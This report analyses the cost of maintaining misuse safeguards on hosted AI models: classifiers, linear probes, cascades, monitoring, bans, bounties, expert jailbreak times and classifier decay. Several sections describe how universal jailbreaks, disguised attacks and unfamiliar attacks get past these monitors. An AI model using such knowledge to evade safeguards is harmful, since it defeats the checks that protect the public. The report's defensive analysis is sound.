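# Keeping misuse safeguards working on deployed AI systems: what it costs, who should pay and who should check

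## What misuse safeguards are and what their upkeep includes

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI system, for instance with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Companies that sell access to models they host, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use several safeguards on each model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, lists the two most common as training the model to refuse malicious requests and monitoring conversations to keep harmful output from reaching the user. It also describes safeguards meant to detect and ban malicious users or to defend against attacks that are spreading on the internet. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds filtering the training data, controlling who gets access, and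 evaluating the model before release.

Upkeep means all the recurring work and spending that keeps a deployed safeguard effective. It is possible only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and after that the developer can neither repair nor enforce its safeguards. The costs described here therefore apply to hosted models.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

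If someone with an ordinary paid account asks a hosted model how to make a chemical weapon, the first obstacle is refusal training, a late stage of training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Plainly worded requests often fail at this point, but the user may then try a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that an amateur weapon-maker would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields a single answer is of limited use.

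If the model does start to answer, a classifier screens the conversation and lets it pass, blocks it or sends it for a closer check. The classifier is a separate, usually smaller, model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a written set of rules on permitted and forbidden content to generate large numbers of artificial conversations, then trained their classifier on those conversations. When a new threat appears, the developer can amend the rules and generate new examples.

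Checking every conversation closely takes a lot of computation, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits the job into two stages. The first stage uses little computation and screens all traffic. It can be set to flag too much rather than too little, because a flag only sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate second stage, which checks the answer together with the request that led to it. In one version of the system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. OpenAI has also added classifiers that read a model's internal activity, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model.

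The closer check either blocks a request or lets it through, and it will sometimes block a harmless request, which is called a wrongful refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. To limit the disruption, Anthropic tells the user about the block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

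If our user's request gets past the live classifier, the developer can still find it afterwards through offline monitoring. Nobody is waiting for an answer at that point, so the developer can use a larger and slower model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper variant that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. The model reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved and whether the model refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

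On Fable 5 this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for misuse that both missed. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about ten thousand flags, and human reviewers would need the priority score to decide which to read first.

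Some misuse is visible only across many requests, each harmless on its own. Such misuse is harder to detect when a business customer has an agreement under which Anthropic retains no conversation data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool, in public beta since November, that looks for these patterns while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI also monitors at the account level. When it judges an account to be higher-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring takes in more context.

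The last step is a ban, which the user can appeal. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. For the previous half-year, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned. These totals include bans for breaching the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so they don't measure misuse, but they do give some indication of workload. Both periods had roughly 3.5 appeals per hundred bans, so appeals grew almost eightfold along with bans. Overturned bans rose from about 3% of appeals to about 11%. The figures don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed its decisions more generously.

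Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. If one layer fails, another may still hold. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, both use the term. A budget has to cover the upkeep of each layer.

### The recurring work

| Layer | Recurring work | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | New training examples; training and testing for each model | Model launches |
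| Screening classifier and closer check | Computation; new training data and retraining; tracking of wrongful refusals | Traffic, new bypasses, model launches |
| Monitoring after the reply | Computation; human review of flagged conversations | Traffic, number of flags |
| Account limits and bans | Investigation of accounts; appeals; vetting of customers who ask for exemptions | Number of users and bans |
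| All layers together | Red-teaming; rewards for reported bypasses; watching for leaked methods; emergency response | Attackers' effort, model launches |

Developers pay for the computation safeguards use in every conversation, whether or not anyone is attacking. Most of the other upkeep is skilled labour, much of it spent looking for ways around the safeguards. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a safeguard, made to find its weaknesses before attackers do. Developers do some of it themselves and pay outsiders for some through bounties. In 2025 Anthropic was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons-related classifiers, with larger sums for methods that worked on more questions and yielded better answers. It also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on sale and for stolen login credentials belonging to customers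 with exemptions. Bounties need upkeep too, because someone who can sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere has less reason to report it. Anthropic planned to check its rewards against those prices.

Safeguards also have to be refitted for each new model. A linear probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, so the next model needs a new one. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February 2026. For Astra, it reran the jailbreaks found in earlier testing to check that the earlier fixes still worked, and began a new wave of red-teaming. The staff time needed can jump around a launch. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards.

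Safeguards also need upkeep that attackers don't cause. In a later post on those safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Ransomware is never allowed. Searching for software flaws is harder to classify, because Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find and to be more permissive about the rest. As competitors' models improve, somebody has to update the rules on which searches to block and retrain the classifier to match.

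### Solved once, or paid for continually

How much it will cost to maintain safeguards in five years depends on what sort of problem misuse is. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes safety problems that people solve once from those that need continuing investment. His example of the first sort is fire-resistant building materials, which, once developed, can also be used in much larger buildings. His example of the second is computer security, because each advance in the underlying systems creates new ways to break in. He also describes a mixed case, in which the main problem is solved but a small permanent overhead remains. Error-correcting codes, for example, dealt with noise on communication lines, but every message since has carried a little extra data to make them work.

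He draws the difference as a curve of *S* against *C*, where *C* is a technology's capability and *S* is the safety investment needed to keep it safe at that capability. Both are measured as total spending to date. For a problem solved once, *S* rises until someone finds the solution and then stays flat. For a continuing problem, *S* rises for as long as *C* does. In the mixed case, *S* rises steeply until the solution is found and then keeps rising slowly.

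Since *S* is a running total, yearly spending on upkeep is the slope of its curve, which is zero where the curve is flat, small where it rises gently and large where it rises steeply. Cotton-Barratt calls the ratio *S*/*C* the safety tax. It shrinks towards zero for a problem solved once and settles at a low, steady level in the mixed case. For a continuing problem, whether the tax rises or falls depends on which of the two totals grows faster, so a safeguard budget could rise every year while falling as a share of what the company spends on its models. He expects the tax to peak at some point, and thinks a high or sudden peak would be harder for developers to coordinate on than a modest permanent tax.

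Cotton-Barratt's picture has capability on its horizontal axis, so it needs adjusting to fit a deployed safeguard. The capability of a model already on sale may hardly change, but the required investment can still rise over time because attackers are adaptive adversaries, who change their methods in response to the defence.

Several results support the view that upkeep is cheap. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation their classifiers need about fortyfold compared with their earlier design. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment improves as the models do, so there is no separate monitor to improve. Repairs can also be quick. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from a red-teaming exercise, generated variations on the attacks in the earlier half and retrained a classifier on them. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%, and producing the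 new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. If one repair also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet, repairs should be needed less often. On this view, the expensive part is building the system, and upkeep is a fixed overhead, like the extra data in an error-correcting code.

The opposing view is that attackers make the expense permanent. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance seemed to depend instead on the effort and money the developer had put into defences. Anthropic has commercial reasons to sound confident, yet it thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Its 2025 experiment is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the attacks in the later half came from people working against the old classifier,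 who had no chance to adapt to the new one. Anthropic expected some future methods to get around such repairs entirely and require new kinds of defence, which it thought could take weeks or months to develop.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different costs. The case that upkeep is cheap is strongest for computation and routine repairs. The case that it will always be expensive shows that new bypasses keep turning up, which by itself is little evidence of what they cost. A dozen a year that each take an afternoon to fix would be a minor expense, while two that each force a redesign would not. Whether upkeep stays expensive depends on how many serious bypasses appear in a year, what each repair costs, and whether those two numbers are rising or falling.

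### Who a safeguard protects

Many of the people who benefit from misuse safeguards will not be customers, whoever pays for the upkeep. Economists call something a public good when one person's benefit from it does not reduce other people's and nobody can easily exclude people from it. A street lamp is a public good because one pedestrian leaves as much light for the next, and the town cannot light the pavement only for residents who have paid.

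A safeguard that keeps someone from building a chemical weapon protects even people who have never used the model, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection of others. The UK AI Security Institute describes a similar but wider benefit, which it calls an adaptation buffer. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives the whole of society time to prepare. But the developer and its customers bear the computing and staff costs, as well as the wrongful refusals.

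Unlike a street lamp, which works whatever the next town does, one model's safeguards may be less useful if an attacker can find an equally capable model with weaker ones, so it also matters what kind of public good safeguards are. Developers also have private reasons to pay for safeguards, because a bypass can interrupt access to their models. In June 2026, the US government learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and placed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic, the method exposed only routine defensive work, but the company had to suspend access for everyone until 1 July because it could not verify its users' nationality.

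## Costing the computation and the wrongful refusals

Two upkeep costs grow with traffic: the computation that safeguards use and the harmless requests they block. The yearly cost of computation is the yearly bill for running the model times the compute overhead, which is the extra computation a safeguard needs as a percentage of what the model needs alone. The yearly cost of wrongful refusals is the number of requests per year, times the share that the safeguard wrongly blocks, times the loss from each block. Published overheads and refusal rates often measure different things under the same name. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from a written set of rules, are the best-documented case.

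### The 2025 system

The first version used two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. According to Sharma and colleagues, the pair added 23.7% to the computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Their earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic.

Sharma and colleagues didn't measure the 23.7% on hardware. They calculated it from list prices and counts of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. AI companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. The classifiers read all of these tokens between them and write almost nothing, so the overhead is roughly:

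(all tokens × classifier's reading price) ÷ (input tokens × model's reading price + answer tokens × model's writing price)

Suppose the guarded model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the classifiers cost $0.80 per million read. An average exchange then costs 6.7 cents for the model and 1.6 cents for the classifiers, so the classifiers add just under 24% to the cost of the model.

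The overhead depends heavily on how long inputs are relative to answers, because the classifiers have to read every input again. Inputs in the sample were about 32 times as long as answers. At the same prices, exchanges with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would have an overhead of about 9%. A company whose customers paste in long documents therefore can't use the figure from a company whose customers ask short questions. List prices also include the seller's profit margin, which cancels out of the calculation only if it is the same on both models.

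The refusal figure is less certain. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2025 announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

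A system's refusal rate depends partly on the settings its developers choose. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives for public collections of prompts, then picked the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. A stricter setting would have blocked more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anyone comparing two systems' refusal rates therefore needs to know how well each system resisted attack at the setting that produced its rate.

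### How the 2026 system cut the cost

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single exchange classifier that reads both, because some answers look harmless unless read with the request. It checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it. This took about 50% more computation than the older design, mainly because it used a larger model to check the answers.

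They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, forming what engineers call a cascade. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of traffic, the average cost per exchange is:

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second for the same traffic, and passed on about 10% of that traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though part of that saving came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software.

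By this point the first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so further savings had to come from there. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with the linear probe, which reuses the guarded model's internal numbers, called activations, and turns their weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* is the list of weights, and *w* · *a* is the weighted sum. The constant *b* shifts the sum up or down, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Training finds the values of *w* and *b* that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

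Two refinements made the probe much more accurate. A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and keep a running average in use. They also gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for rating the innocent opening of a conversation as harmless when the conversation later turned dangerous.

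Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Using a probe therefore reduces *c*₁ in the cascade formula almost to zero, and the average computation becomes about *e* × *c*₂.

The production system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score, weighted 55%, with the separate classifier's, weighted 45%. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier could therefore each catch some attacks that the other missed, and together they did better than either alone.

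Other experiments also suggest that reusing the guarded model's computation adds little overhead. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request, while a probe that shared the model's own computation added about 4. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared a more elaborate probe with the smallest of three separate guard models. The probe setup ran more than twice as fast and used a gigabyte less memory.

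The second stage of a cascade checks only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first stage misses. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested first stages that can run on an ordinary processor, including one that judged requests by their vocabulary. When attacks came from sources outside its training data, it confidently classified 72% of them as harmless, so the second stage never checked them. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their two-classifier cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. That protects against methods the developer has already seen, but a new kind of attack could still get through. A budget that counts the savings from a cascade should therefore include the cost of regularly testing the first stage on unfamiliar attacks.

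### Reading the published results

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute cost (last generation = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
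| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 |

The compute figures are consistent with each other. If the two-stage cascade's compute is 27.8, and that is 0.43 times the compute needed to run its second stage on all traffic, the second stage alone would use about 64. The production system runs a similar classifier on 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5.

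That 3.5% is a share of the older safeguard's cost, not the compute overhead. If the older safeguard added 23.7%, the production system would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar overhead of roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". But Anthropic's refusal figures come from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overhead percentage depends on how much the model costs to run. If the same second-stage check adds 1% to the cost of one model, it adds 5% to the cost of a model that is a fifth as expensive to run.

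Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of total inference costs (the costs of running a trained model to answer requests) on some models, but he doesn't say which models or which generation of classifier. A budget should allow for both figures, with 1% for an efficient system on an expensive model and 5% as the more cautious assumption.

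Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system flagged during a month on live traffic. In the table, the last-generation system refused 0.073%, which makes the fall just under a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two before it. Even the table's comparison is rough, because the systems didn't all guard the same model. The rates also include requests that the classifiers were right to block, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be somewhat lower.

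The robustness estimates are less certain than their precision implies. At the previous generation's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They found one, but even at the old rate there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming discoveries were independent. Between tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have drawn more effort against the newer systems. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic greatly reduced the computation the classifiers need without any visible loss of robustness. It is less clear whether the newest system is much harder to break.

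### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $500 million a year on inference before adding safeguards, its users send 10 billion requests a year, and each wrongful refusal costs it $0.05 in lost business.

The classifiers cost $118.5 million a year at an overhead of 23.7%, and $5 million at 1%. If they make up 5% of total inference costs, as Amodei reports for some models, they cost about $26 million. That is slightly more than 5% of $500 million because his total includes the classifiers themselves.

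At a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38%, the developer blocks 38 million requests and loses $1.9 million. At 0.05%, it blocks 5 million and loses $250,000. The table gives a rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system, which works out to a loss of $365,000. Reaching 0.05% therefore saves $1.65 million if the developer starts from 0.38%, but only $115,000 if it starts from 0.073%.

On these assumptions, computation costs far more than wrongful refusals, but that result depends on valuing each lost answer at $0.05. This is what an answer costs to produce, since the developer spends $500 million to answer 10 billion requests. Many answers are worth more than that to the person asking. With a 1% overhead and a 0.05% refusal rate, the two costs are equal when the average wrongful refusal costs $1. If one wrongful refusal in a hundred wastes an hour of a scientist's time, and that hour is worth $100,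 those refusals alone bring the average to $1. Most of that loss falls on the scientist, so it won't appear in the developer's accounts.

### Who gets refused

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions than on everyday ones. Google DeepMind has published more detailed figures for cyber misuse, where harmful requests closely resemble the daily work of people who defend computer systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

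| Harmless test material | Wrongly flagged by the selected probe | Wrongly flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Experts chose the security questions because they were hard to classify, so the rates for typical security work are probably lower. Someone who sends 100 questions like these a week could expect the probe to flag about seven, while an ordinary programmer could expect fewer than one flag per 100 requests. A developer that serves many security firms should estimate a refusal rate and a loss per refusal for each group of customers, then add up the results.

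To set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues also had to decide how much each kind of mistake mattered. They gave a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the rate of false alarms on the difficult security questions. These weights partly reflect how common each kind of request is, so they don't mean that a security researcher's lost answer matters 25 times less than anyone else's. But a developer has to weigh wrongful refusals against missed attacks before it can set a threshold, even if it never estimates their cost in dollars.

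### Figures from other developers

Kramár and colleagues' results on Gemini confirm the saving from probes. Their best probes came close to the accuracy of a full language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. But when the researchers had another model disguise each attack, the selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 21% for Flash alone. They conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

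OpenAI's published figure is much higher than Anthropic's. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal OpenAI model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some recent launches, this reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If the remaining 84% went on running the guarded models, the overhead was up to about 19%. The figure is a maximum, and it covers a wider range of harms than Anthropic's classifiers do, including self-harm and unsafe images. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and heavy use of the reasoning model, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. A developer that does the same should budget for a higher overhead in the first months after a launch than in the rest of the year.

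In a small case study, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a cost of $0.017 per thousand queries for a first classifier and $0.24 when a second model also checks them. At the two-model price, screening the 10 billion requests in the worked example would cost $2.4 million, although longer requests would cost more.

The study also shows that a low refusal rate is hard to measure. The system flagged none of 150 harmless queries, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. In the worked example, that rate would mean 250 million wrongful refusals and a loss of $12.5 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless queries with no false alarms, and those queries would have to resemble real traffic.

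### What the estimates leave out

Outsiders can rarely check developers' cost and refusal figures because developers hold most of the real traffic data. Anthropic measured the cost and refusal rate of its own system. Cunningham and colleagues published the results at ICLR 2026, but peer reviewers normally judge a manuscript without access to the company's logs. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked versions of the system to test its robustness, but this did not check the cost figures.

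The estimates also cover only part of the misuse a developer has to guard against. Anthropic's four-system comparison concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another domain needs its own rules, training data and thresholds, and its harmful requests may be harder to tell from legitimate ones, as the Gemini figures show for cybersecurity. An extra probe takes almost no compute to run, but each domain sends more traffic to the compute-heavy second stage and adds wrongful refusals. These increases may not be proportional to the number of domains, because some flagged requests will overlap.

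Finally, the 1% figure excludes the cost of the research that made it possible. Cunningham and colleagues put no price on their work, but their paper has 29 authors and covers four systems that faced almost 1.7 million red-teaming queries in total. Suppose the research took ten people a year at $500,000 each, or $5 million. The developer in the worked example saves $113.5 million a year in computation, so it would recover the $5 million in a little over two weeks. A developer with an inference bill of $10 million would save about $2.3 million a year and need more than two years, by which time it would probably have replaced the model and need a new probe. Smaller developers therefore gain a great deal when larger ones publish their methods, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did here, but must still pay for their own training data, testing and staff.

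## Measuring how long a safeguard stays effective

The faster a safeguard weakens, the more often its developer has to pay for new testing and retraining. Developers often can't see this happening, because someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to use it has good reason to keep quiet. Researchers therefore rely on three indirect measures: how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, how many serious vulnerabilities testers find per thousand attempts, and what share of new attacks a classifier misses if nobody retrains it. Only the last of these tracks decline over time, because the other two measure a safeguard's strength on the date of the test.

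### What each measure counts

Testers measure expert hours by timing how long it takes to find a working universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute counts a jailbreak as successful only if it reliably extracts forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Even so, Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the institute, and says the team is working on better ones.

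The estimate is rough partly because of luck. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, a single success after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. To turn hours into a lifespan, a developer also needs to know how many hours of skilled work attackers are putting in. If a jailbreak takes seven hours of skilled work, the safeguard lasts about seven weeks when attackers put in a combined one hour a week, and about half a day when they put in 100.

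Hours spent testing a safeguard are easy to confuse with the hours needed for a successful attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing on the company's biological safeguards. That total measures the testers' effort and doesn't show when, or whether, they broke the safeguards.

A vulnerability rate, such as one serious vulnerability per 198,000 queries for Anthropic's newest classifiers, pools the work of many testers, so it depends less on one person's luck. At that rate, attackers sending 50,000 queries a month, as skilful as the testers', would find a serious vulnerability about every four months, and attackers sending a million would find about five a month. But real attackers may be much more or less skilful than the testers. Weak attempts count in the total, so a developer could make its rate look better by recruiting less able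 testers.

To measure how an unchanged classifier's miss rate changes over time, researchers need a collection of attacks with known dates. They train the classifier on the early attacks and test it on later ones. The result is an average over only the attacks that somebody collected. Even if the classifier misses just 5% of them, an adaptive adversary who discovers which ones it misses can use one of those every time.

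### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures on expert hours come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose December 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. The safeguards on both systems still failed, as had those on every other system the institute had tested by then.

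The tester found and applied an already public weakness on the first system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Much of the fortyfold difference between the two times could therefore come from the extra work of inventing a method. If the first developer had blocked the public method, its system might have lasted much longer too.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Under the same assumption of a constant chance of success, if two systems were equally strong, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first for only about one pair in 41. However, the institute had studied more than 30 systems and picked this pair to illustrate progress, so a gap this large was more likely to appear somewhere in its records by chance.

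The tests also differ from a real attack. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's biological safeguards between May and August 2025, before and during the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Testers had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic relied on non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

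These conditions make a test faster than an attack from outside. They also make it more useful to the developer, because testers can find a weakness in one layer without first getting through the others. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some, OpenAI changed the product, and in response to others it changed enforcement or trained the classifiers further. Testing then began again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar process for its own classifiers. A time measured in one of these rounds therefore applies to a version that the developer may since have replaced.

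By the end of the work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI argues that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker doing the same, and that a ban would eventually follow. Measuring only the expert hours needed to break a system leaves out this chance of detection. Two systems could each take seven hours to break, but the first might raise hundreds of flags and the second none. The first would be much safer in practice, provided that somebody acted on the flags. A test report should therefore give the number of flags as well as the time.

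### Does strength come from investment?

The institute found large differences between systems and between types of misuse. According to Davies, one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers also varied, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Developers still differed widely in July 2026, when *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the most resistant of four leading models cost more than 100 times as much to break as the least resistant under identical conditions.

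The UK AI Security Institute thinks, based on differences like these, that strong safeguards come mostly from effort and investment. The main rival explanation is that models become harder to fool as they become more capable. Davies recalls that people once thought a smart enough model would understand what an attacker was doing and refuse to help.

To check this, the institute used data from a public competition, run with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents with many kinds of harmful request. It compared each model's resistance with its capability, measured by its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

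This is weak evidence of a relationship, and the data are compatible with a modest benefit from capability or with none. The correlation coefficient is the square root of R², or about 0.31, and Davies notes that more capable models did tend to resist slightly better. A correlation of that size would need a sample of about 40 models to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. The data offer little support for the hope that better models will make safeguards unnecessary.

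Ruling out capability does not by itself show that investment is the cause. The institute gives no figures for what each developer spent, so nobody can plot safeguard strength against spending as the institute did with capability. The institute does know a good deal about what the companies did, including which extra classifiers they added and how hard they looked for jailbreaks, so its judgement is better informed than an outsider's, but readers can't check it.

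The comparison between domains is the strongest evidence for the UK AI Security Institute's view. One model takes five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects. Classifiers that cover only biology can explain this gap, which the model's general capability can't. But the institute also points out that some domains are easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses. A developer can block questions about dangerous pathogens more strictly than questions about software flaws, since fewer customers will complain.

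Companies may also choose to invest in the domains where defences work best. If so, the thirtyfold gap between biology and other subjects overstates what the same money would achieve elsewhere. A developer that has spent $10 million on biological safeguards can't assume that another $10 million would make its cyber safeguards as effective.

The competition results also don't quite fit the investment theory. The companies with the most capable models can usually afford the most safety work, so if that work helped against all attacks, more capable models should have been more resistant. One possible explanation is that developers concentrated on a few domains such as biology, while the competition covered many others. The evidence shows that a developer shouldn't expect a more capable model to come with stronger safeguards, but it isn't good enough to estimate how many extra hours of resistance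 a given sum would buy.

### Following one classifier for ten months

The institute compared systems whose developers were still improving their defences. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they stop. It uses 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts were real messages to a chatbot, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from internet forums. For the other 3,000, the researchers used archived copies of a website where people voted on jailbreaks. They estimated the daily popularity of 76 jailbreaks, then drew ten a day at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising totals.

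A classifier trained on the first month of data ran unchanged on the next nine. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end. If the miss rate rose steadily, it passed 1% after about six weeks. The size of the increase is uncertain because the classifier's average catch rate over the whole period had a margin of error of about two percentage points.

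The researchers then tried retraining the classifier. In one version, people labelled every new prompt as harmful or harmless. In the other, the current classifier labelled the new prompts and its successor trained on those labels, which required no human work. The table gives the average share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Who labelled new prompts | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
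|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | – | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| One month | Weekly | Classifier | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly | People | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One week | None | – | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly | Classifier | 0.3% | 2.7% |
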